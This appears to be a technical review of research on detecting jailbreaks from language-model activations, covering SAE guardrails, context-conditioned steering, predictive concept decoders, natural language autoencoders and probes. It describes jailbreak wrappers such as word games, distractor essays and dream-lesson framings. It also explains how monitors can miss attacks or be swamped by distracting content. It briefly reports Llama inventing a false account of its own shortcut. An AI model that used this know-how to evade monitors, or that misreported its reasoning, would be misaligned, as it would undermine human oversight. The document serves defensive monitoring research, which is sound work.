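The researchers took 1,500 harmful prompts, 500 from each of three public collections, and had GPT-4.1 disguise them as indirect questions that all start with "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario". They then trained their own SAE on the model's activations for these prompts. The SAE converts 2,048 numbers from the attention part of the first layer into 8,192 features. Most of these features were of little use, so the researchers filtered them next.

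Aswal and Hudelot excluded features with an average activation of 0.005 or less as dead, which left 473. For the 100 tokens on which each remaining feature was strongest, they measured how varied the tokens were, their average length, and the share that were stopwords such as "the" and "of". The features formed two clusters. GPT-4.1 labelled the features from the same token lists, dividing them into 339 "junk" features and 134 "rich" ones, which largely matched the clusters. One junk feature was strongest on the word "here", always in the opening phrase that all the prompts shared. One rich feature responded to text about law enforcement, crime and evading capture.

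The filter therefore discards a feature that detects the wrapper. This is reasonable if the phrase is only an artefact of how the prompts were made, but it shifts the guardrail towards detecting harmful subject matter rather than jailbreaks themselves. No step so far uses harmless prompts. A feature counts as "rich" if it responds to varied, meaningful words, so a feature for police work could pass the filter even if it is just as active on crime fiction.

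The original guardrail gives each rich feature r its own threshold, usually set from the feature's mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r on the training data:

τ_r = μ_r + γσ_r

A feature "fires" on a token when its strength exceeds τ_r. Aswal and Hudelot compared five rules for turning these firings into a decision. One blocks the prompt if any rich feature fires on any token, and its opposite requires all 134 to fire somewhere. Two rules count firings over the whole prompt. The last blocks a prompt if at least p features fire on the same token, in other words if

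max over tokens t of Σ_r φ_r(t) ≥ p

where φ_r(t) is 1 if feature r fires on token t and 0 otherwise.

Like an any-of-50 rule for graded descriptions, the any-feature rule has too many chances to raise a false alarm. On a 40-token prompt, 134 features have 5,360 chances to fire, so even a 0.1% rate of stray firings would give about five per prompt. In the experiments, this rule blocked 91% of the harmless prompts. The same-token rule, with p = 8, gave the best balance of the five rules. It makes use of the features' lack of specificity. Every rich feature responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of the 134 responded to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", which covers a large share of the training labels. When eight such features fire on one token, the token is probably linked to several risky themes. But an operator can't tell which harm is involved, and Aswal and Hudelot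 left guardrails for single categories to future work.

ConceptGuard, the December 2025 version, changes both how features are selected and how they trigger an alarm. It separates rich features from junk ones, first by the share of junk among their top tokens and then by their type-token ratio (distinct tokens divided by total tokens). A linear classifier then computes a score φ from the rich features, and the guardrail blocks the prompt if φ > 0. A list of weights thus replaces a rule that a person could state in a sentence, but each weight still belongs to an individual feature, so an operator can check which features contributed most to a score.

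What the guardrail detects is less clear. Aswal and Hudelot write that they discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer, to study only successful jailbreaks. Yet in their results, Llama itself refused about 22% of the harmful test prompts, so they are unlikely to have filtered the test set this way. They chose the model's first layer because early layers hold simpler features, but at that depth the model has had little chance to combine the words of a prompt. The features may therefore reflect the prompt's vocabulary more than any judgement of harm, and a text filter could pick up much of the same information.

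### Comparing a request with and without its wrapper

ConceptGuard chooses its features by the kind of words they respond to. Assogba and colleagues, at Apple and ETH Zurich, instead wanted features that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. Their method, CC-Delta (Context-Conditioned Delta Steering), was built to mitigate jailbreaks by changing the model's activations, and it never raises an alarm. A detector could still choose its features the same way, by comparing a harmful request with and without the jailbreak.

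Take the request "Tell me how to build a bomb" and the same sentence inside a long role-play prompt. Comparing the two prompts as wholes would mostly bring up features for role-play, because most of the second prompt *is* role-play. Assogba and colleagues therefore look only at the tokens of the request, which appear in both. The words are the same, so any difference in their features must come from the surrounding context. For pair i, they average each feature over the T request tokens in both versions and subtract:

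**d**⁽ⁱ⁾ = (1/T) Σ_t **z**_t (bare) − (1/T) Σ_t **z**_t (wrapped)

If a feature averages 0.8 on the bare request and 0.3 on the same words in the wrapper, its difference is 0.5, which means the wrapper weakens the feature. A negative difference means the wrapper strengthens it. The training data had 2,020 pairs of bare and wrapped requests, made from five jailbreak templates. The request has to appear word for word inside the jailbreak, so attacks that paraphrase it can't be used at this stage.

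A statistical filter then picks out the features that change consistently:

1. It drops any feature whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs. A change that nearly universal probably reflects the format of the templates.
2. For each remaining feature, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the median difference is above or below zero. This test uses the ranks of the differences and doesn't assume a bell curve.
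3. A correction for multiple testing limits the share of false discoveries to 5%. Without it, a 5% cutoff applied to 65,000 features that don't respond to the wrapper at all would let through about 3,250 by chance.
4. The survivors are ranked by R_f = |median| / (standard deviation + ε), where both are taken over the feature's differences and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top n go on to the next stage.

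None of this uses feature labels. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to steer models with SAE features may have failed because they used only a handful of features and relied on machine-written labels to find them. In their own tests, effective mitigation often required tens to hundreds of features.

To mitigate an attack, CC-Delta shifts the selected features towards their values on bare requests:

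**z′** = **z** + α(**m** ⊙ **Δ**)

Here **Δ** is the average of the differences, **m** is 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and α sets the strength. The SAE's decoder turns **z′** back into an activation, CC-Delta adds back the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the model continues from there. For fixed settings, this is the same as adding one constant vector to the activation, so the SAE doesn't have to run during use. A feature-based detector does have to run the SAE, because it needs the values of **z** for each new prompt.

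The results support the selection method. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out either token matching or the statistical filter made the trade-off between safety and usefulness worse. The features also helped against attacks that rewrite the request, although the training pairs contained no such attacks. These experiments show that changing the features affects the model's behaviour, but not that measuring them would identify a jailbreak.

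The method would need several changes before it could be used as a detector. A monitor gets only one version of each prompt, with no labels showing which tokens are the harmful request, so it can't compute **d**. It could track the selected features over all tokens, but they weren't ranked by how well they work this way. Suppose a feature's strength ranges from 0 to 2 depending on the request, and the wrapper lowers it by 0.02 in 80% of pairs and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The shift is regular enough that the feature could pass the test and rank highly, but you couldn't tell from a strength of 0.98 on a single prompt whether a wrapper was present. A detector needs features whose values on jailbreaks overlap little with their values on ordinary prompts.

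The pairs also contain only harmful requests. A role-play wrapper around a question about baking bread might shift many of the same features. An alarm based on those features would then detect the wrapper whether or not the request inside was harmful. Assogba and colleagues did not limit the pairs to successful attacks either. They chose jailbreak types that worked at least 30% of the time on at least one of their models, so many of the prompts probably failed. A detector meant to catch harmful requests in successful jailbreaks would need wrapped harmless requests and failed attacks as contrasting examples.

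## Can a decoder answer from a short list of features?

The predictive concept decoder (PCD) is an attempt to combine a decoder's direct answers, which are hard to check, with a list of features, which can be checked but needs interpretation. Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce released it in December 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. An encoder reduces the subject model's activations to a short list of features, which they call concepts. A decoder then answers questions in plain language, and that list is its only information about the activations.

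### The bottleneck

For an activation **a**, the encoder computes

**a′** = W_emb TopK(W_enc **a** + **b**_enc)

W_enc scores m features, and only the k highest scores are kept, as in a TopK SAE. W_emb turns these scores into a vector, **a′**, that the decoder can take as input. An SAE is trained to make its output resemble the original activation, whereas a PCD's **a′** only has to be useful to the decoder, whose only inputs are **a′** and the question.

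The subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the decoder is a fine-tuned copy of it. There are m = 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in the activation, and k = 16 of them are active on each token. The encoder takes activations from layer 15 and its output goes into layer 0 of the decoder, the same pair of layers that LatentQA uses.

A list of 16 active features takes up less than 1% as many bits as the activation it describes. At 16 bits per number, the activation for one token takes up 65,536 bits. Specifying which 16 of the 32,768 features are active takes about 196 bits, and their strengths take another 256. However, each token has its own list, so a 100-token prompt gives the decoder up to 1,600 entries. That is too many for a person to read at a glance, though many are probably repeats.

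The encoder never receives the question. If it did, and an operator asked whether the assistant was about to explain how to build a bomb, the encoder could work out the answer itself and use feature 7 for "yes" and feature 8 for "no". The decoder would reply correctly, but the list would contain only a verdict, without the evidence for it. Because the encoder has to produce the same list for every question, its 16 places are best used for features that help with many of them. A companion post, *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, describes the purpose of the bottleneck as keeping the answers grounded in the model's representations. The post favors sparse features because people can inspect them, not because they solve the problem of overlapping concepts that SAEs were designed for.

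General-purpose features have a drawback for jailbreak detection. TopK keeps only the 16 strongest features for each token, so a feature can be dropped even if it hasn't weakened. If a request inside a dream story activates 16 features, such as those for dreams, classrooms and storytelling, more strongly than "explosives", the decoder doesn't receive "explosives" for that token. A wrapper that adds a lot of distracting content could therefore keep the harmful features from reaching the decoder.

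### Training on web text, then on questions

Few datasets pair activations with questions and correct answers, so most of the training uses ordinary web text. Huang and colleagues cut each passage into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The subject model reads the prefix and the middle, and the encoder compresses its activations on the middle. The decoder gets the compressed activations and has to predict the suffix, one token at a time. If the suffix has n tokens s₁, …, sₙ, the loss is

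L = −Σ_t log p(s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, **a′**)

where **a′** stands for the encoder's output on all the middle tokens.

For example, the prefix might describe a football match, the middle might be "the crowd went silent as he", and the suffix "stepped up to take the penalty". The decoder doesn't see the prefix or the middle as text. To predict "penalty", it needs the features on the middle tokens to show that the passage is about football. The prediction errors adjust both the encoder and the decoder, so the encoder learns which features are worth passing on. Each passage follows the markers that open a chat and a user's turn, which makes the web text look like a message to the assistant.

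The decoder is trained to predict how the web page continues, which may differ from how Llama would have continued it. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match Llama's own next-token probabilities by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They expected this to help, since the purpose of a PCD is to predict the subject model, but the interpretability of the features stopped improving earlier than with the simpler loss, so they kept the simpler one.

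After pretraining, the decoder can continue text but hasn't learned to answer questions. The second stage fine-tunes it on SynthSys, a dataset of questions about what the subject model has inferred about a user. The encoder stays frozen at this stage, so fine-tuning can't change what its features respond to, and labels written beforehand still apply.

### Keeping features in use

If all 32,768 features were used equally, each would be active on one token in 2,048, but training tends to leave many of them inactive. A feature outside the top 16 has no effect on the decoder's prediction, so training can't use the prediction error to improve it. The selected features do improve, which makes it harder for the others to enter the top 16. When nothing was done to prevent this, the number of active features dropped substantially during a training run on 72 million tokens.

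The remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective. It raises the scores of up to 500 inactive features at a time on incoming activations, so that some of them get back into the top 16. Once features are selected, training on the prediction error can adjust them as usual. The term has a weight of 10⁻⁴, and Huang and colleagues found that the results were not very sensitive to this weight or to the limit of 500.

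Huang and colleagues had first tried two simpler remedies, neither of which helped much. The first was to give all feature directions the same length, in case features with longer directions were being selected only because of their length. The second was to start with 4,096 active features, as many as an activation has entries, and gradually reduce the number to 16 over the first tenth of training, which had worked for SAEs. They did not try to adapt another standard SAE remedy, in which the inactive features reconstruct the error left by the active ones, because it would have doubled the number of passes through the decoder, which is an entire language model.

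Inactive features affect interpretability scores as well as efficiency. Features that are active more often generally scored better, and many inactive ones scored poorly. The average score over a whole dictionary therefore partly reflects how many of its features are in use. A dictionary with many inactive features is also effectively smaller than its total feature count suggests.

### Interpretability as the training data grows

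Huang and colleagues compared how interpretable the features were using an "auto-interp" score, which measures how well a feature's machine-written label predicts its activity. The scores of the PCD's features rose as pretraining data increased. The loss doesn't reward features for being easy to describe, so the improvement came from training the encoder to help the decoder.

The comparison used three kinds of SAE:

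- an ordinary TopK SAE;
- an SAE whose reconstruction replaces the activation inside Llama, and which is trained to leave Llama's predictions on the middle tokens unchanged;
- the same, but with the predictions on the suffix tokens.

The last two help to show whether the PCD's decoder matters. Like the PCD, they learn from predictions instead of reconstruction, but the original Llama makes the predictions. The third also shares the PCD's emphasis on later text.

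Some measures stopped improving between 72 and 144 million tokens. This plateau affected all the methods trained with KL-based objectives, including two of the SAEs, so the cause is probably not just how the PCD's encoder and decoder interact. Huang and colleagues think that further progress may require richer objectives or better architectures. Language models are usually trained on far more than 144 million tokens, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to be the limit.

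Allowing more active features seemed to help slightly, but Huang and colleagues note that this makes the list harder for people to interpret. Changing the number of trainable parameters in the decoder had no clear effect on the features.

A good auto-interp score shows that a feature's description fits, but not that the feature is relevant to a jailbreak. One PCD feature, described as mentions of "jeans" or "denim", could score very well and still be of no use to a jailbreak monitor.

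### Does the decoder lose anything?

In the first test, the decoder answered questions about user attributes left out of fine-tuning. If the training questions covered users' ages and jobs, for instance, a held-out question might be whether a user is married. This tests whether the decoder has learned to use the features in general or has memorised which features go with which training answers.

With little pretraining, the bottleneck limited the decoder's performance, but performance improved with more data. Huang and colleagues checked this by removing the bottleneck after training and giving the decoder the full activations. This improved accuracy at 18 million tokens of pretraining but reduced it at 36 and 72 million. They take this as a sign that the encoder had learned to pass on the relevant information more effectively. Another possible reason is that the decoder had become more dependent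 on the encoder's particular output. A decoder that wasn't trained on full activations may do badly on them even if they contain more information. The improvement with the bottleneck in place is better evidence for their view.

Huang and colleagues also trained a LatentQA decoder as a baseline. It was stronger than the original LatentQA because it had the same pretraining on 72 million tokens of web text and the same fine-tuning on user questions as the PCDs. It has the same architecture as a PCD with no bottleneck, so any difference between the two must come from training. They report that PCDs consistently outperformed LatentQA in their case studies, though in some cases only the version that doesn't use a list did.

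In one such case, a user asked Llama for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and supplied the answer as a secret hint that Llama was told not to mention. When asked afterwards whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama tended to make up a clever trick. The PCD without a bottleneck was best at revealing the hint, and the LatentQA decoder was a close second. The PCD that used 16 features did worse than both, and achieved a non-trivial success rate only when pretraining reached 72 million tokens. The hint was written in the user's message, so a decoder could succeed by restating the message.

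In another test, the user's message was just "Hi," so the decoder could not succeed by restating the prompt. For each of 58 concepts, such as trumpets or oceans, Huang and colleagues had a language model write two similar passages, one of which hinted at the concept. They subtracted the activations on one passage from those on the other to get a direction for the concept, and added this direction to Llama's activations on "Hi." They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The PCD named the added concept much more often than either the LatentQA decoder or Llama itself, although it had not been trained on altered activations. As pretraining increased, the version with 16 features caught up with the one that had no bottleneck. This is the clearest evidence that a short list of features can contain the information the decoder needs. But an artificially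 added concept may be unusually easy to pass on, since a strong push in one direction is what puts a feature in the top 16.

Their jailbreak experiment showed that the bottleneck's effect varies a great deal between wrappers.

### Joining a decoder to a ready-made dictionary

The most convenient way to build such a system would be to train a decoder to answer questions from the features of an existing labeled SAE. Huang and colleagues tried this with a frozen SAE encoder, and it performed poorly. This is probably because the SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation, so features that account for a large part of the activation take up places in the list even if they don't help predict what comes next, and a frozen encoder can't be adjusted to what the decoder needs.

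SAE features may still suit human readers. In a separate comparison, their labels were more often directly relevant to an added concept than those of PCD features, so the best dictionary for a person may not be the best one for a decoder. An operator who wants both may have to train a new dictionary together with the decoder and label it, even if good SAEs already exist for the model.

Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem. They predict a set of named concepts and then base their decision on those alone. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, concepts chosen in advance may not be predictive enough for the task. These models often do significantly worse than ordinary ones once researchers control for information leakage, where the concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts.

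This kind of leakage is also a concern for PCDs, because their encoder and decoder are trained together. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied it in natural language autoencoders (NLAs), where a verbalizer and a reconstructor also train together. He generated small artificial texts from a template, so he knew which statements about them were true. In all five standard training runs, the pair developed a private code, in which the verbalizer stated something false and the reconstructor relied on it. One code used a detail that appeared in the text after the activation was recorded, so the activation could not have contained it. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of coded statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements kept their effect.

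Dingeto did not test PCDs, and a PCD's encoder has less freedom than a verbalizer. The encoder is a single linear layer with a cut-off, and anyone can check what a feature responds to by running the encoder on text, without the decoder. But the decoder could still learn to read more into a feature, or a certain combination of feature strengths, than the labels suggest. If the "classroom" feature happened to be strong whenever a dream wrapper succeeded, the decoder might correctly report a jailbreak while the list showed only a lesson. A check like Dingeto's could train a second decoder separately on the same frozen features and test whether it gives the same answers.

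A list also leaves out how its features are related. "Explosives", "police" and "explaining" could all be active when a character tells the police about a bomb, and also when a character explains how to hide one from them. The tokens on which each feature is active can reveal some of these relations, but the encoder handles each token separately. Huang and colleagues suggest encoders that read across tokens or represent relations between features, and *Scalable end-to-end interpretability* proposes replacing the list with logical formulas. Huang and colleagues also suggest reading several layers of the subject model, but Bauer and colleagues found that giving activation oracles more layers reduced the training loss and did not substantially improve results on later tests.

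## How often have decoders recognised a jailbreak?

Huang and colleagues tested their PCD on jailbreaks that had got past the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The decoder received features from the prompt, not from Llama's answer. The researchers asked it what the assistant was thinking about and measured the awareness rate, the share of the decoder's answers that named the harmful action. With its usual 16 features per token, the decoder named the action half the time on one kind of jailbreak and less often on another.

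### Jailbreaks that worked at least once

GPT-5 proposed 50 harmful actions that Llama typically refuses to explain, such as building a bomb or stealing a car. Huang and colleagues put each action into three wrappers based on known attacks:

- a word game, which splits the name of the action into separate words and gives them to characters who tell a story together;
- a set of distractors, where the harmful request is a small part of an innocent essay, and the essay is one of several unrelated tasks;
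- a dream, in which a student attends a lesson on the action and the model has to fill in what the teacher taught.

Llama answered each of the 150 combinations up to ten times, stopping when GPT-5-mini classified an answer as a successful jailbreak. A small minority of combinations failed all ten times and were removed. Few test sets are screened this carefully to remove attacks that never work.

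The bar for success was still low, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to accept any answer directly relevant to the harmful request, even if the answer would not help anyone carry it out.

Counting a prompt as a jailbreak if any of ten attempts succeeds also includes prompts that rarely work. If Llama complies with a prompt 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The activations on such a prompt are the same whether Llama goes on to comply or refuse, because it computes them before it samples the first word. The experiment therefore tests whether a decoder can name the harm in a prompt, not whether it can distinguish attacks that will succeed from those that will fail.

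### What counted as awareness

The researchers used three versions of the question because the answers in early trials depended on its wording. One asked what the assistant was thinking about, one asked for the main thing, and one asked for a surprising thing. For each method and jailbreak, they kept the version that gave the highest awareness.

Every question also asked for an answer in one short sentence. Huang and colleagues added this because Llama's own answers, their baseline, were long and contained traces of possible awareness, which made them hard to grade. Short answers are easier to grade, but the limit may have lowered the baseline's score by removing traces that a monitor could have used.

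GPT-5-mini graded each answer without being told which method had produced it. Its instructions offered five categories, although the main text of the paper lists only four and leaves out the one for answers about the wrapper:

- the answer names the harmful action;
- it mentions only the wrapper, such as a story or a classroom;
- it gives instructions for the action instead of answering the question;
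- it is a refusal;
- it is something else.

Only the first category counts as awareness, and the answer has to name the full action. In the word game, listing the separate words is not enough.

An alarm wouldn't need to be as strict as the awareness rate. The decoder is a fine-tuned copy of Llama, so it can refuse a question or follow a jailbreak, much as Llama would. If it refuses to describe what the assistant is thinking about, or starts explaining how to commit the crime, an operator has good reason to look at the prompt. The awareness rate counts both responses as misses, so the decoder might catch more jailbreaks than that rate suggests.

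In another respect, the grading was generous. GPT-5-mini was given the name of the action and only had to check whether the answer mentioned it. An operator monitoring unknown prompts couldn't supply that name, so the grader would have to decide whether an answer describes anything harmful, which is harder and leaves more room for false alarms.

Huang and colleagues compared the decoder with a LatentQA decoder that had the same pretraining and fine-tuning data, and with four ways of asking Llama itself. Two of these continued the conversation and asked Llama what it had been thinking about. The other two showed Llama a transcript and asked what "the assistant" had been thinking about. They ran each version with the full jailbroken answer and with the answer removed, because including the answer could make Llama refuse, and removing it could lead Llama to respond to the jailbreak instead of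 the question.

None of the four baselines tested whether the prompt was a harmful request, as an ordinary text filter would. Llama also had to describe its supposed thoughts, which it may do badly even when it can recognise a dangerous request. Beating these baselines is therefore little evidence that a decoder would beat a text filter.

### The awareness rates

The PCD did best on the dream wrapper, where it reached 50% while all other methods stayed below 30%. Taken literally, "all other methods" includes the same PCD without its bottleneck, so on this wrapper the short list worked better than the full activations. With about 50 prompts per wrapper, the standard error on a rate of 50% is at most about 7 percentage points, so a lead of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to chance alone.

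The word game gave the opposite result. Removing the bottleneck more than tripled the awareness rate, even though the decoder was never trained on full activations. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the PCD's rate with the bottleneck must have been below 34%.

One likely reason is that the word game spreads the harmful action over several tokens, while the dream and distractor wrappers contain it as a single phrase. In the word game, the decoder has to infer from the tokens' separate lists that the words belong together, and an answer that names only some of them scores zero. With the other two wrappers, a decoder could in principle succeed by restating a phrase from the prompt.

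Averaged over all the settings, PCDs did better than both LatentQA and asking Llama what had happened. The results varied a lot, though, and in some cases the PCD was only about as good as asking Llama.

Without its bottleneck, the PCD did substantially better than the LatentQA decoder, although the two differ only in their training. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer-grained concepts. If so, a developer could train a decoder on short lists of features and then run it on full activations. This would have helped on the word game, but the operator could no longer trace the answer to a short list of features.

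More pretraining generally raised awareness. Huang and colleagues compared PCDs trained on 9, 18, 36 and 72 million tokens of web text, and awareness of the word game emerged only at around 72 million. They used the 72-million-token model for their main tests because its features were the most interpretable before the scores levelled off. They trained encoders on up to 144 million tokens but did not run the jailbreak test at that size, so it is unclear whether awareness of the word game would have kept rising.

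The number of active features also affected awareness. The decoder had trained with 16 features per token, and giving it 32 at test time increased awareness. Giving it 64 sometimes reduced awareness, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the input differing too much from the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because full activations also differ from the training data and they helped a great deal on the word game. Perhaps the lower-ranked features add more noise than information.

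A PCD may be able to do better than these rates. The decoder was fine-tuned only on questions about users, so any success on jailbreaks came from generalisation. Fine-tuning it on jailbreaks would probably raise its score on similar attacks.

### Why 50% awareness is not a detection rate

Huang and colleagues scored no harmless prompts in this experiment, so its false positive rate is unknown. A useful control would put harmless actions in the same wrappers, such as a dream about a bread-baking lesson. Another would use harmless prompts that mention harm, such as a history essay about a bombing. Huang and colleagues also ran the decoder on the 50 harmful requests without a wrapper, but they asked it why Llama refused, so they didn't measure an awareness rate for those prompts either.

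Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and a monitor catches half of them. For half of its alarms to be right, its false positive rate f would have to satisfy

0.5 × 0.001 = f × 0.999

which gives f ≈ 0.05%, or one harmless prompt in 2,000. A small control experiment couldn't establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms on 150 harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

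Decoder studies on other subjects have included harmless controls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, ran their test for evaluation awareness on ordinary coding transcripts. But we can't infer a PCD's false positive rate for jailbreaks from their result, because they used a different decoder and asked it a different question.

Choosing the best of three question wordings also inflates the awareness rates. The size of the effect depends on whether Huang and colleagues chose one wording per wrapper or one per prompt, and their description could mean either. Suppose every wording has a true awareness rate of 20%, the decoder's answers are independent, and each wrapper has 50 prompts with five answers per prompt. Choosing the best wording for the whole wrapper would raise the expected rate to about 22%, while choosing it separately for each prompt would raise it to about 35%.

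All methods benefited from this choice, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects the rates themselves. If one wording really is better, an operator could legitimately use it, but would have to find it on other prompts first, since nobody can pick the best wording for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

The experiment also covers only three wrappers and one subject model, which has 8 billion parameters. It doesn't include attacks found by automated search. Huang and colleagues didn't test a linear probe or a detector built on SAE features on the same prompts. They did train SAEs, but they compared them with PCDs on other tasks. Their jailbreak results therefore can't show whether asking a decoder works better than classifying features.

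### Descriptions inside and outside an attack

Another way to look for false alarms is to compare a decoder's output on an attack with its output on the harmless text around it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with 4.7 million descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without taking a question. Their data covered models that lie or hide a secret, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a model's input to replace its original task. They did not test jailbreaks.

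They used the publicly released NLAs for four open models to generate a description for every token of each transcript. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then answered a fixed yes-or-no question about each description. It did not receive the transcript, so it couldn't find the attack by reading it there.

For the OpenPromptInjection dataset, the grader judged whether the description indicated that the token belonged to an instruction hidden in the input. In a typical transcript, a single user message contained a film review followed by an injected instruction. The table gives the share of tokens for which the grader answered yes.

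| Subject model | Injected text | Rest of the user's message | System message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3% | 1.6% | 47.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.3% | 1.7% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.4% | 0.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |

The grader answered yes 13 to 66 times more often on injected text than on the rest of the user's message. This is good evidence that NLA descriptions can locate an attack. An attack usually covers many tokens, so at least one is likely to have a revealing description even though most do not.

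The grader also gave false positives on the system message, which contains the developer's legitimate instructions, because it mistook many descriptions of them for signs of a hidden instruction. In all four models, the grader answered yes more often on the system message than on the attack. A monitor could exclude the system message, because the chat format marks where it begins and ends. Harmless instructions in a user's own message would be harder to exclude, since most requests to a chatbot are instructions.

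The low rates on the rest of the user's message were measured per token, not per prompt, and on prompts that contained an attack, so they aren't false positive rates for ordinary prompts either.

The difference between tokens and prompts matters a great deal, as a dataset of lies shows. Liars' Bench contains both lying and honest replies, so the honest ones serve as a control. On Llama-3.3-70B, the grader found signs of deception at 4.5% of tokens in lying replies and 0.6% in honest ones. For a reply of 100 tokens, and assuming that each token is independent, an alarm that needs only one such token would catch

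1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% of lies

but it would also flag

1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45% of honest replies.

In practice, neighbouring descriptions probably resemble each other, so both figures would be lower. A monitor could also require several suspicious descriptions before raising an alarm, which would lead to fewer false alarms but more missed lies.

The results on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game, are less encouraging. The grader judged whether each description showed the model obeying an instruction from its input instead of doing its original task. It answered yes for 68% to 86% of all tokens, depending on the model. Within the user's message, it answered yes 11 to 25 percentage points *less* often when the attack had succeeded.

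Torrielli and colleagues explain that the prompts in this dataset contain an instruction to protect an access code. When the model obeys, the description mentions a model following an instruction, which is enough for the grader to answer yes even though the description doesn't make clear whose instruction it is. A jailbreak monitor could have the same problem if it asked whether the model was "complying with a request", because a model also complies with harmless requests.

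The two prompt-injection tests use different data and different questions, so they don't prove that descriptions are better at locating suspicious text than at revealing what the model is doing. But a monitor meant to predict whether an attack will succeed needs descriptions that reveal what the model is doing, and the Tensor Trust result shows that a plausible question can produce a signal that tends to predict the wrong outcome.

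Torrielli and colleagues also looked for ways to generate fewer descriptions. The released NLAs generate about 130 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 140-token transcript takes about 18,000 tokens. A small classifier selected 5% of the tokens, about seven in such a transcript, using only the chat format and each token's position. On OpenPromptInjection, describing only the selected tokens produced at least one relevant description 99.5% as often as describing every token. Describing the same number of randomly chosen tokens did so 76.1% as often.

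Position was so useful partly because each dataset put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. A jailbreak's writer can put the harmful request anywhere in the message, so position might help less there. The success rate also measures only whether a relevant description turned up, not how often the seven descriptions would raise a false alarm on a harmless prompt.

### Identifying a state is easier than checking a claim about it

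An NLA's description can clearly belong to a particular conversation and still get an important detail wrong. In the draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï tested two abilities separately. Identification means working out which activation a description came from. Discrimination means distinguishing a true description of an activation from a false one that closely resembles it.

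The experiments used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from conversations with real users. The NLA's reconstructor, which turns a description back into an activation, acted as a stand-in for a human monitor. For a description c and an activation **h**, it gave the score

s(c) = cos(R(c), **h**)

where R(c) is the reconstructed activation and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A true description passes the test if it scores higher than a false one. This favours the NLA, because the score uses the real activation, which a human monitor couldn't interpret, and because the reconstructor trained together with the model that wrote the descriptions.

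In the identification test, the description of each of 40 conversations was compared with eight descriptions of other conversations. The correct description won all 320 comparisons. In a harder version, the reconstructor matched a description to the correct activation out of 40 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

For the discrimination test, a separate language model changed one claim in the description and little else. For example, it changed trademark compliance to copyright in a description of what a user was asking about. The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The test covered 35 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result could be due to chance.

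The training objective may explain this. It rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, but doesn't compare true claims with false ones. On average, changing one claim to a false one increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording the description without making any claim false increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Using the description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

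The test assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but NLA descriptions often contain false details. If the claim that the editor changed was already false, neither version should score higher, and such cases push the overall score towards 50%. A better way of using the reconstructor's output might also detect more false claims. In a related test, a small trained classifier distinguished original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on the false claims.

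*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* did not test jailbreaks. The false claims it studied were about the contents of the conversation, so it provides no evidence about claims that concern a model's plans. But a jailbreak monitor may have to make similarly fine distinctions. "The assistant is about to explain how to make a bomb" and "The assistant is about to explain why it won't help make a bomb" share a subject and most of their words, but they call for different responses from an operator.

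The result may not apply to decoders that answer questions. Their fine-tuning rewards a correct answer over an incorrect one, and some of the PCD's training questions require it to choose between specific alternatives. The awareness rate doesn't measure how well a PCD makes such distinctions about jailbreaks, because a PCD gets full credit for naming the harmful action whether Llama is about to explain it or refuse. Researchers could test this directly by asking the decoder whether Llama will answer or refuse prompts about the same harmful action, some of which Llama nearly always answers and some of which it nearly always refuses.

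## How well do feature-based detectors perform against a plain probe?

A linear probe is the obvious baseline for a feature-based detector. Both use the same activations, but the probe is easier to train and takes less compute to run. An SAE is therefore worth the extra work and compute only if it catches more jailbreaks or makes alarms easier to understand. A probe is harder to beat when its developers have built it carefully.

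### A probe in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic developed to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores both the prompt and the answer, token by token, while Claude is writing. Scoring the answer helps against attacks that scatter a request across, for example, the functions of a program, because the request often becomes recognisable only when the model reassembles it.

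Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may open with a page of harmless text, and a harmless exchange could open with the same page. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% throughout that page. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They average the probe's raw score s over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm:

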